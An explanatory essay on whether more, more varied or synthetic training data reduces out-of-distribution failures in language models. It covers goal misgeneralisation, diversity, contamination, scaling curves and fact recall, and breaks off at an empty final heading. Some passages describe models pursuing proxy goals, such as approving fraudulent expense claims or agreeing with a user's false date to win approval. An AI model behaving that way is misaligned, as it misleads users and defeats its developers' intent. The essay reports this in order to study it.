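# Does more and more varied training data reduce out-of-distribution failures in language models?

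## What counts as an out-of-distribution failure, and what "more data" can mean

A language model is a program that predicts text, trained on a large collection of examples. Inputs that differ systematically from those examples are out-of-distribution (OOD), and models are usually less reliable on them. The standard remedy is more training data, more varied data, or synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Whether this works depends on the kind of failure. A model may be unable to do the task in the new setting. It may also competently do something its developers did not want, because the intended aim and a different one called for the same behaviour throughout training. It is an open question whether data alone can correct the wrong aim as well as the inability.

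### The training stages and the training distribution

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good worked example because its developers published all of the training data, which most developers do not do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on about 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

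Olmo 3 then goes through midtraining on 100 billion tokens of selected text, with a lot of code, mathematics and question answering, and some instructions and worked reasoning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. After midtraining, Olmo 3 is trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, so that it can handle longer documents.

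Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference tuning shifts the model towards the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A source of tasks together with its scorer is called an environment. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of post-training for the Olmo 3 family. That is under 1% of the total, but post-training is where developers most directly set how the model behaves towards a user.

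The training distribution is the pattern of what appears in the training data and how often. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) write it as a probability p(x, y), where x is an input and y is its output. This is the product of p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), which output goes with it. A test is in-distribution if its data match the training data in both factors, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if either differs. If only p(x) changes, the inputs are unfamiliar but the task is the same. If p(y|x) changes, the same input can have a different right answer. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review.

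Each training stage has its own distribution, so an input is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular stage. A situation can be common in the pretraining text but absent from the fine-tuning examples meant to determine how the model behaves in it. Developers' choices also largely determine these distributions. The Olmo team filtered its web pages and PDFs down to English, so a Finnish prompt is out-of-distribution for Olmo 3.

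### Four ways for an input to be new

New wording is usually the mildest kind of distribution shift. For example, the training data contain many questions about when the pharmacy closes, but a user types "till when can I pick up my tablets".

A new combination joins familiar parts in a way that never occurs in the training data. For example, a user might ask for a rude German letter to be turned into polite English, when the model has seen many letters translated from German and many rude letters rewritten politely, but never both changes made at once. Researchers call success at this compositional generalisation.

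Problems can also be longer or harder than the ones in training. Adding up a receipt of fifty items takes the same procedure as adding up one of five, but gives ten times as many chances to make a mistake.

Finally, two goals that agreed in training can conflict in a new situation. Suppose that users in the training conversations nearly always approved of correct answers, so that answering correctly and getting approval amounted to the same thing. The two goals conflict when a new user insists that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067 and wants the model to confirm it.

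In all four examples, the right answer to each input stays the same and only the input distribution p(x) shifts. The formal definition therefore does not distinguish the Hastings case from the pharmacy case. The two cases differ in the training data, which fit two rules that disagree on the new input.

### Incapable, or capable of the wrong thing

Suppose a model that handles expense claims was trained on data from one office, where every legitimate claim had a receipt and no illegitimate claim did. The intended goal is to approve legitimate claims. Approving any claim with a receipt is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour during training. When the firm opens a branch in Osaka, the model misreads the Japanese receipts and returns nonsense totals, which is a capability failure. When someone in the old office claims for a family holiday with receipts attached,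 the model reads and totals the receipts correctly but approves the claim, which is goal misgeneralisation. Training on more receipts in more languages would help with the capability failure, but it wouldn't stop the model from approving the holiday claim unless the new data happened to include distinguishing cases, such as claims with perfect receipts that the firm rejected.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* how this can happen even when the developers scored every training example correctly. Two of the many possible settings of a model's parameters can do equally well on the training data and still differ on new inputs. Which one training reaches depends on the learning method's built-in biases and partly on chance, such as the random starting values. Extra data on which both settings do equally well therefore cannot rule out either one.

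They produced both kinds of failure in a single agent. It moved through a simulated three-dimensional world and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that followed that order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the bot and kept collecting penalties. Its competence lowered its reward, since standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

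In their language-model example, they prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues about evaluating sums. Each sum had exactly two unknown variables, and the model had to request their values before computing the answer. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" The ten dialogues were equally consistent with a rule to ask for missing values and a rule to always ask something before answering.

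Shah and colleagues say a model has a goal if its behaviour looks like a good solution to some task, even if nothing inside the model represents that goal. They consider it capable of the intended task if a better prompt or a little further training would quickly make it perform well. Both tests leave room for argument. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied game-playing agents, whose grasp of how the game works can be separated from the reward they appear to pursue. In the game CoinRun, for example, one agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues warn that capabilities and goals are hard to separate in supervised learning, and most language-model training is supervised. A sceptic could call "What's 6?" clumsy copying of a pattern. But the model gave the right answer, 8, once the user had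 supplied the 6, which rules out a simple inability to add.

### Volume, diversity, coverage and quality

"More data" can mean at least four changes. Volume is the number of tokens, examples or episodes. Diversity is the number of different wordings, tasks, sources or situations, whatever the volume. Coverage is whether the data include the kind of situation in which a failure would occur. Quality is how accurate, clear and useful the individual examples are.

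Two datasets of a million examples each can differ greatly in variety. One might consist of the question "What is A plus B?" with a million different pairs of numbers, and the other of a thousand templates, about prices, distances, ages and so on, each filled in a thousand times. If the test is a sum in a template that neither dataset contains, ten million examples of the first kind would be no better than one million, because the phrasing never changes and so nothing in the data separates the arithmetic from the phrasing. The second dataset does separate them, because it presents the same arithmetic in a thousand phrasings.

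Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, ran nearly this comparison. They trained very small language models to apply a replacement rule to a string of letters. For example, the rule "iss becomes art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They held the total at a million examples and varied the number of distinct rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules consistently failed on unseen rules, however many examples of each rule they had received. Models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded, even with few examples per rule. The sharp change from failure to success is more interesting than the exact minimum, which the paper puts at 300 rules in one passage and 500 in another. There is no reason to expect either number to carry over to a full-size model.

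Varied training data can still leave out the kinds of cases a model later fails on. When Zhang and colleagues drew all their training rules from one narrow family, such as patterns of heavily repeated letters, the models failed on less restricted rules. Mixing several families helped, but only if the mixture was rich enough. Similarly, the thousand arithmetic templates all use addition, so none covers subtraction. The Gopher prompt has the same kind of gap, and adding a thousand dialogues with two unknowns each, however varied their phrasing, would still not show what to do when there are none.

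Raw web text is much less diverse than its volume suggests. The Olmo team found that 67% of the 38.7 billion web documents that had passed its first filters were exact duplicates, and deleted them. It also repeated data it wanted more of. For example, it turned 137 billion tokens of code into 409 billion in the training mix by using each token about three times on average.

Quality is the least neutral of the four terms. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to grade web pages, using chat transcripts, answered instructions and plain-language explanations as good examples and general web text as bad ones. A page therefore counts as high-quality if it resembles a helpful answer. Selecting such pages can narrow the range of text even as it improves the average page. The team limited this narrowing by ranking pages within each of 24 topics.

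### Measuring performance out of distribution

To measure OOD performance, a researcher needs two test sets that were not used in training. One contains the same kind of data as the training set, and the other differs from it in a known way. The difference between the model's scores on the two sets is the generalisation gap.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built such sets for mathematics, using 40 problem templates with adjustable difficulty. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by RL on problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, then tested it on new problems at those levels and on harder ones. On logic-grid puzzles, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points in-distribution and 53 points OOD. On geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. To test new combinations, they trained the model on two skills separately and tested it on problems that needed both. It improved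 on each skill, but the improvement mostly failed to carry over to the combined problems. The model is small and dates from 2024, so these results illustrate a method of measurement but are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

The gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy can widen even when OOD accuracy improves. In both the logic puzzles and the geometry, OOD accuracy rose, but in-distribution accuracy rose more, so the gap widened by 8 and 23 points, respectively. These figures contradict the paper's remark that RL consistently narrows the gap. A training method could also narrow the gap by reducing accuracy on familiar problems, so interpreting the gap requires both scores.

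A score also doesn't distinguish inability from a wrong goal. The expense model gets zero for both the Osaka receipt and the holiday, and the two failures can be told apart only by looking at what it did with each claim.

*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for AI agents that are supposed to improve with experience, explains why it is hard to choose how far a test should differ from training. If the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure the test requires, a gain may only reflect reuse of a template, but if training and test have nothing in common, the lack of a gain shows only that there was nothing to transfer. The benchmark therefore spreads individual rules across five training tasks and recombines them in five held-out ones, with a record made in advance of which parts of the test have a counterpart in training.

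### Contamination

A test stops being OOD once similar material enters the training data. This is called contamination, and in the simplest case the training data contains the test items themselves. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a published set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's RL data. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

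Filters that look for matching strings can catch copies of that kind. They do badly on what Spiesberger and colleagues call semantic duplicates, training items that are worded differently from a test item but are enough to learn how to solve it. The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining text. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

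To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of long narrative reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half that the model had not seen in any form. Training on the corpus items closest to MuSR in topic, none of them duplicates, barely changed the score. Keeping a test item out of training is therefore not enough if the training data includes rewritten versions of other items from the same benchmark. Scores on a control test of detective stories stayed flat, which the researchers take as a sign that the gain was shallow and confined to MuSR. They acknowledge that this control is weak because the model was near chance on it from the start. Training on duplicates of MBPP items also raised the score on a related coding test from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning.

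They then tested a more realistic amount, four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples, on three models. The models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than they did after a clean run, although part of the difference for Olmo arose because its score fell in the clean run.

Adding training examples that resemble a known failure extends coverage and may well fix the failure, but the test that exposed it then no longer measures performance on anything new. One reply is that this hardly matters, because users get what they need if developers bring every common task inside the training distribution. Spiesberger and colleagues grant much of this but argue that filling in a distribution, even perfectly, may not be equivalent in practice to generalising beyond it. The difference should matter most for failures that nobody has anticipated, because developers can't write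 training examples for them.

These checks require access to the training corpus, which most developers do not give. Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for experiments in which researchers assume, without verifying it, that the test differs from the training data, often because they cannot see the training data. Hidden contamination can also distort research on training methods. Ettinger and colleagues point to RL experiments in which meaningless rewards raised scores as much as correct ones did, which they attribute to test material in the models' midtraining data. For a closed model, outsiders can write new test items after its release, or report a related control test on which the model scores well above chance. They cannot search the corpus, so documented cases of contamination come disproportionately from developers who allowed access to their data.

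## Pretraining text and performance on unseen text

Nearly all of a language model's training data is pretraining text, so a developer trying to reduce OOD failures could start by changing that text. Researchers usually measure the effect with loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 5% gives 3.0. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens.

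Loss falls predictably as models and training runs get bigger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic scaling law as L = L∞ + A·C^(−α). C is model size, data or compute, L∞ is a floor that scaling cannot get below, and A and α are positive constants fitted to the measurements. In many language-model experiments α is small, so each further improvement requires a large increase in C. If α were 0.1, for example, halving the distance to the floor would take about a thousand times as much compute.

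### Loss-to-loss scaling

A scaling law of this kind describes one training corpus (collection of text) and gives no prediction for other text. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, therefore compared losses with each other directly. They trained 88 models on each of six corpora, 528 in all, with between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They then plotted each model's loss on its own training corpus against its loss on a different text. The models trained on any one corpus fell on a single smooth curve, a pattern known as loss-to-loss scaling. The fitted formula is:

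L₂ ≈ K · (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

L₁ and L₂ are the same model's losses on the two texts. E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on this corpus could reach on those texts with unlimited size and data, so L₁ − E₁ is how much further the loss on the first text could fall. K and κ (kappa) are fitted constants.

If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line and L₂ falls K times as much as L₁. If κ is above 1, returns diminish. For example, as models trained on web text with little or no code got better at English, their predictions of code improved less and less. For many question-answering tests, κ was below 1, so the gains accelerated. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that these questions resemble rare parts of the corpus, which a model learns only once its loss is low.

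E₂ matters most for OOD performance because it depends on the training corpus. The estimated floor on an unseen corpus was often well above what a model could reach by training on that corpus, even for SlimPajama and SmolLM, two seemingly similar mixtures. Lowering this floor requires different text, since more of the same text only brings a model closer to it. The floors are extrapolated from small models, and the researchers checked their curves only up to 20 times the compute used to fit them.

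### Changing the corpus, the architecture and the size

All of those models shared one architecture (network design) and one training recipe, so the experiment could not show whether the curve depended on either. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the set-up at a time. They trained models from scratch on three corpora: FineWeb-Edu, web pages selected for educational value; C4, a cleaned general web crawl; and a version of The Pile, a mixture of sources such as academic papers and code, without its copyrighted parts. They used two architectures: Llama, a transformer like most current language models, and Mamba, a state-space model that works quite differently.

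They trained models of 59 million to 420 million parameters, varying the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), the length of text the model reads at once, and the settings of the training algorithm. Adding published models of up to 20 billion parameters gave them over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They measured each checkpoint's loss on five general corpora and nine question-answering and common-sense tests. On the tests, they counted only the loss on the correct answer.

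Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially, while the other changes generally moved it very little. The area between fitted curves was 0.17 to 0.22 when the corpora differed and at most 0.03 otherwise. Larger models and models trained for longer were further down the same curve.

Some individual losses, from models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training, show the pattern:

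| Trained on | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on The Pile | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.02 | 5.73 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.01 | 5.27 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 5.96 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.23 | 6.07 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 4.05 | 2.95 | 6.25 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 4.13 | 2.94 | 6.34 |

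Whether The Pile or C4 is better training data for unseen text depends on the text. The Llama models trained on each predict FineWeb-Edu, which neither was trained on, almost equally well. But the C4 model has lower loss on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue, and the Pile model has lower loss on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

Swapping Llama for Mamba usually makes a difference of about 0.1 or less. The exception is ARC-Easy for the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, where the gap is 0.46. That is twice the gap between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and those trained on The Pile. A slightly smaller pair of models shows a similar gap. It is therefore safer to conclude that architecture hardly matters for average losses than for any particular test.

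A developer who trains a bigger model, trains for longer on the same corpus, or adds more text of the same kind can expect loss to fall on both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) text. How much OOD loss falls for a given drop in loss on familiar text depends on the composition of the corpus rather than its size.

We can't tell from the experiment which aspect of composition is responsible, because the three corpora differ in diversity, coverage and quality. In one narrower comparison, published models trained on The Pile and on a deduplicated copy of it fell on slightly different curves, so removing repeated text had an effect even without adding a new source.

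Some published models also did not follow the curve expected from their corpus and architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, but they did not test this. They studied only pretraining, so it is unknown whether the curves hold after post-training.

### Earlier evidence on mixing sources and adding text

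Earlier research on images had suggested that the choice of training data affects robustness. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to recognise images from captioned pictures, on six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia and Reddit. They compared accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with accuracy on four related sets, such as sketches of the same objects. No source was best on all four related sets. Training on Shutterstock pictures gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit pictures gave the most robustness to objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

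Models trained on a mixture of two sources were less robust than models trained on the better source alone and more robust than models trained on the worse one. This was true both for a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a general web crawl, and for all 30 million pairs from the two sources. Robustness here means accuracy on the shifted images at a given ImageNet accuracy, so a larger mixture can still be more accurate overall. A mixture may also be a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect, since it avoids the worst result on each.

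The benefit of more pretraining text varied by task. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took versions of RoBERTa, an older language model, pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each version on labelled examples and compared OOD scores between models with equal in-distribution scores. More pretraining text raised the average OOD score for classifying the sentiment of a review and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It made no significant difference on average for finding an answer in a passage, although it helped on one biomedical test set.

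The same researchers trained models of several sizes, from another family, to classify single sentences from film reviews. The larger models did better on single sentences but no better on full-length reviews.

*LLMs on the Line* found that training on more tokens never moved a model off its curve. This finding and the RoBERTa result could both be right despite their apparent conflict, because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned every model and measured task scores, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss without fine-tuning.

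### From loss to task scores

Lower loss does not reliably lead to better scores on downstream tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or flat to show a usable trend.

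Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that the ranking of two corpora can depend on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, pretraining on the RedPajama corpus looked better than pretraining on C4 when they measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured loss on computer code. An exchange rate is therefore always relative to some first text. When they repeated their main comparisons with C4 in place of FineWeb-Edu as the first text, the corpora still produced separate curves. This supports the claim that data matter but doesn't settle which corpus is better.

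Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They kept the data mixture fixed, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted a simple law that predicts a test score directly from training compute. Its predictions on 12 tests were off by about 2 percentage points on average for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used in the fit. The fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes the region where sudden jumps begin.

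Part of the disagreement comes from how accuracy is measured. An answer counts as correct only when the model gives it a higher probability than any wrong answer, so the right answer's probability can rise a lot without changing the score. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mamba models never beat chance on a harder set of science questions, yet their loss on the correct answers fell along the usual curve.

Scale alone predicts performance best when the training data stay the same, so it is of limited use to a developer who wants to know how a model would perform if trained on a new mixture. The developer still has to do some training on the new data, though perhaps not much. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained eight models on a new corpus and combined the results with their existing ones, which let them predict the corpus's loss curve nearly as well as they could from 88 models trained on it. Their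 method predicts loss, so it doesn't remove the uncertainty about task scores.

### Why larger models learn rarer tasks

Two models on the same curve can differ in what they can learn. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) starts from a scaling law with separate terms for size and data, L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Unlimited data would remove the last term but leave A/N^α, which is larger for a smaller model. If the law holds at that limit, a small model can never learn some of what a large one learns from the same mixture, no matter how much of it the developer supplies.

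To find out what the small model misses, the researchers inserted two invented tasks into the pretraining text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Each example consisted of two tokens from a set of 100, followed by the answer. In one task the answer depended on a hidden ordering of the tokens, and in the other it was their sum in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum. The researchers held out half of each task's 10,000 examples for testing. They varied how often examples appeared, from about a thousand per batch (the text processed before each parameter update) to one every ten batches.

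Larger models learned the rare tasks much better than smaller ones did. They also answered the test examples correctly, so they had not merely memorised the training examples. Huang and colleagues propose that interference explains the difference. Each rare example adjusts the parameters slightly towards solving the task. In a small model, the adjustments for ordinary text undo this progress before the next rare example arrives, whereas a large model keeps some of it.

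Two results support this account. Models learned the task less well when the same number of examples came in clumps separated by long gaps. In a model with 20 million parameters, the direction of the adjustments for ordinary text overlapped only erratically with the direction that would improve performance on the task, and in a model with a billion parameters the two hardly overlapped at all.

In the clock-arithmetic task, only larger models that received frequent examples went from memorising them to solving new ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be more efficient than enlarging the model. Including a situation in the training data may therefore not be enough if it is very rare. The evidence is limited to two artificial tasks and to models of at most 4 billion parameters. The test examples also came from the same tasks as the training examples, so the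 experiment concerns rare inputs more than new kinds of input.

### What average loss hides

A task as rare as the rarest in that experiment has almost no effect on average loss. The longest training runs used about 210 billion tokens in 50,000 batches, or 4.2 million tokens per batch, so one example every ten batches means one answer in about 42 million tokens. A model that went from random guessing to perfect answers on that task would lower its average loss by less than a millionth.

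Larger groups of text can also fall behind while the average improves. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three corpora and tested them on written English from different countries. As compute increased, loss fell for every country, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canada and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. The gap tended to shrink faster, or grow more slowly, for countries with more English speakers online.

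In another of their tests, however, gaps between academic subjects mostly closed with scale. On Anthropic's evaluations of risky AI behaviour, risks related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, although adversarial risks did not. Some kinds of behaviour can therefore get worse even as average loss falls.

Even if the loss on a single correct answer falls, the model's most likely answer may still be wrong. Suppose a user insists that the Battle of Hastings was in 1067, and further training raises the probability of "1066" from 5% to 40%, with the remaining 60% on "1067". The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.0 to 0.9, but the model is still most likely to agree with the user.

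Being correct and winning approval don't conflict in most test text, so a model that aims to be correct and a model that aims for approval could fall at the same point on a loss-to-loss curve. The curves are good evidence about how capability carries over to unfamiliar text, but very weak evidence about goal misgeneralisation.

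## Learning a fact from many wordings

A model can predict a sentence well and still fail to produce the fact in it when a user asks in different words. Researchers study this with invented facts because they know every wording the model has seen. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) replaced language with an artificial substitute, which let them vary the number of wordings while keeping the number of times each fact appeared about the same.

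### A stream of facts and a stream of filler

Each training sequence in the experiment is 50 tokens long and combines a factual stream with a statistical stream. The factual stream provides one of 100 pairs of tokens, a source and a target, which stand for something like "Peru" and "Lima". The statistical stream provides the other 48 tokens, which are filler from a vocabulary of three. A Markov chain generates the filler, so the probability of each filler token depends only on the previous filler token.

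A template fixes those probabilities and the two positions where the fact goes, with the source in the first half of the sequence and the target in the second. It roughly represents a way of phrasing something. The ten templates differ only in their filler in one version of the experiment, only in the positions in another, and in both in a third.

The diversity level, DIV, is the share of the ten templates in which each fact appears during training. At 0.1 a fact appears in one template, and at 0.9 it appears in nine. A full run has 30,000 steps of 64 sequences, so each fact appears about 19,000 times at every diversity level. The filler is freshly generated each time, so the text containing a fact varies even at 0.1.

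In the test, the model receives the first half of a sequence, including the source token, and writes the second half. It has recalled the fact if the only fact token it writes is the right target. The researchers also checked whether it put a fact token in the right place and whether its filler followed the template's probabilities. The OOD test pairs facts and templates that each appeared in training, but never together.

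### When diversity is essential and when it only slows learning

At every diversity level, the models eventually recalled all the facts when tested on the templates used in training, but they took longer when each fact had more templates.

In new pairings, the effect of diversity depended on how the templates differed. When the positions varied, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates made severe errors. For example, when both positions and filler varied, a model trained at a DIV of 0.1 recalled 48% of facts in new pairings after 10,000 steps. When the positions were the same in every template, low diversity only slightly delayed recall, probably because the model could use the fixed position to find the information it needed. But in that version, when DIV was below 0.3, the model's filler probabilities drifted away from the correct ones as training went on.

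The best diversity level also depended on the length of training. After about 3,000 steps, models trained with intermediate diversity had the best recall in new pairings, but the high-diversity models had caught up by 16,000 steps. At 3,000 steps the high-diversity models were also doing badly on familiar pairings, so they needed more training. The low-diversity models were nearly perfect on familiar pairings but failed on new ones, and more training did not help them unless the positions were fixed. A developer who compared datasets after a short run could therefore pick the wrong one.

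With enough training, mid- and high-diversity models succeeded on all three measures in this test. Very low-diversity models still failed at recall after longer training, and this failure appeared in models with one, four and ten layers. A harder test combined the filler pattern of one template with the positions of another. Scores were lower than on the ordinary OOD test, but diversity and long training helped in the same way.

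### Retraining only the output layer

Behnia and colleagues then looked for the part of the model responsible. The last layer of a language model, called the unembedding or output layer, converts the model's internal representation of the text into a score for each possible next token. If a model trained on low-diversity data had represented the facts properly and the fault were only in its output layer, replacing that layer with a newly trained one would fix the problem.

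The researchers took a model trained on data with a diversity of 0.1, froze everything except its output layer, then reset that layer and retrained it on data with a diversity of 0.9. Performance barely improved. When they instead froze the body of a high-diversity model and retrained its output layer on low-diversity data, it generalised perfectly. So the low-diversity model's internal representations were inadequate. Kirichenko and colleagues had argued in 2022 that retraining the output layer is enough to stop a model relying on spurious correlations, but it was not enough here. The good representations were also fragile. When the researchers unfroze the body of the high-diversity model and continued training on low-diversity data, its performance fell.

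The output layer also contributes to the failure. In another experiment, the researchers trained new models on low-diversity data after copying in frozen parts of a model trained on high-diversity data. Recall after 10,000 steps was 5% when they copied only the input embeddings, which turn each token into numbers, and 89% when they copied the output layer as well. Copying the output layer alone sped up learning but did not prevent the eventual failure.

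A short decomposition explains why training can end up in the wrong place:

L_total = L_seen + L_unseen

L_seen is the loss on fact-template pairs that occur in training, and L_unseen is the loss on the rest. Training reduces only L_seen, and on low-diversity data it ends at parameters where L_unseen is still high. Shah and colleagues described the same ambiguity for goals, but here more varied data resolve it, because each added template shows the fact in a context where the narrower solution fails. Behnia and colleagues leave open whether the added data eliminate the bad solutions or just make the good ones easier to reach.

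### Paraphrases and forms of request

Varied wording also helps in experiments with real language. Behnia and colleagues build on a study of invented biographies by Allen-Zhu and Li, which found that a model could learn to answer questions about a person only if pretraining had presented the facts in several wordings. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) reports that accuracy on a set of facts about companies rose with the number of paraphrases per fact and began to level off at about three.

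Paraphrasing is partly a way to repeat a text without the model overfitting to it. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text helped for up to about 20 exposures, after which performance dropped sharply, while paraphrases kept helping until about 40. This was true only of models with at least 7 billion parameters, and paraphrasing slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. Larger batches, which mix more general text into each step, prevented most of this drop without any paraphrasing. But they did little to help models learn the facts themselves, and paraphrasing still worked better for this in the larger models.

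In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning a fact from practice in retrieving it. They first trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries. One copy was trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B". The other was trained on the same facts as statements and in four more forms, including a question and "Capital of A: B". They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The table gives the share of new capitals that each copy produced correctly.

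| Prompt | Statements only in the first stage | Five forms in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |

The first copy had learned the new capitals but could hardly produce them unless the prompt resembled the training sentence. Its accuracy on the list prompt, "- Capital of X:", stayed at zero even with four times as much training on the statements. The second copy's practice carried over to facts it had seen only as statements. Practice on currencies instead of capitals gave 90% accuracy on the list prompt, and practice on capitals with wrong answers still gave 64%, so much of what carried over was the form of the request rather than facts.

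The improvement did not generalise far, though. The two prompts that share no pair of adjacent tokens with any practised form improved much less than the list prompt, which is one of the practised forms with a dash in front.

Jang and colleagues also compared two ways of rewriting a small share of the new facts. When they wrote 5% of the facts as requests, the model answered the list prompt correctly for 38% of the facts it had seen only as statements. When they used paraphrased statements instead, it answered correctly for 0.3%. Both datasets had more varied wording than the original, but only the one with requests included the kind of wording the test required.

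In this experiment, the model already contained the missing answers. Jang and colleagues took the internal state that the statement prompt produces just before the answer and substituted it into the model while it processed the list prompt, which raised accuracy from 0% to 96%. Failing to retrieve a stored answer is a milder problem than the one in *Facts in Stats*, where low-diversity training produced poor representations. It may also shrink with better pretraining, since Qwen2.5-1.5B, a somewhat larger model, got 60% on the list prompt without special practice or any intervention.

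### The reversal curse

Rewording a fact can also change the order of its two halves. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. They invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. The name always came first for one group of 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. Each of these facts had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. A third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

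The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, named the right person for 96.7% of new prompts about the description-first group. When the prompt gave the name and asked for the description, the model scored 0.1%. For the name-first group, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. In reverse, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Increasing the dataset from about 3,000 examples to 40,000 made no difference.

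The likely cause is that next-token training works in one direction. Training on "A is B" makes the model more likely to predict B after A, but does not require it to predict A after B. The model can infer "B is A" from "A is B", since it does so when the fact appears in its prompt.

The 30 paraphrases let us distinguish volume, diversity and coverage. Repeating a sentence adds volume. Paraphrasing it in the same order adds diversity, and the model handled new phrasings in that order. Restating it with the description first adds coverage of questions that start from the description, which the name-first paraphrases did not provide.

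Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity child 33% of the time. The researchers could not see GPT-4's training data, so they treat this result as tentative.

### Supplying the missing direction

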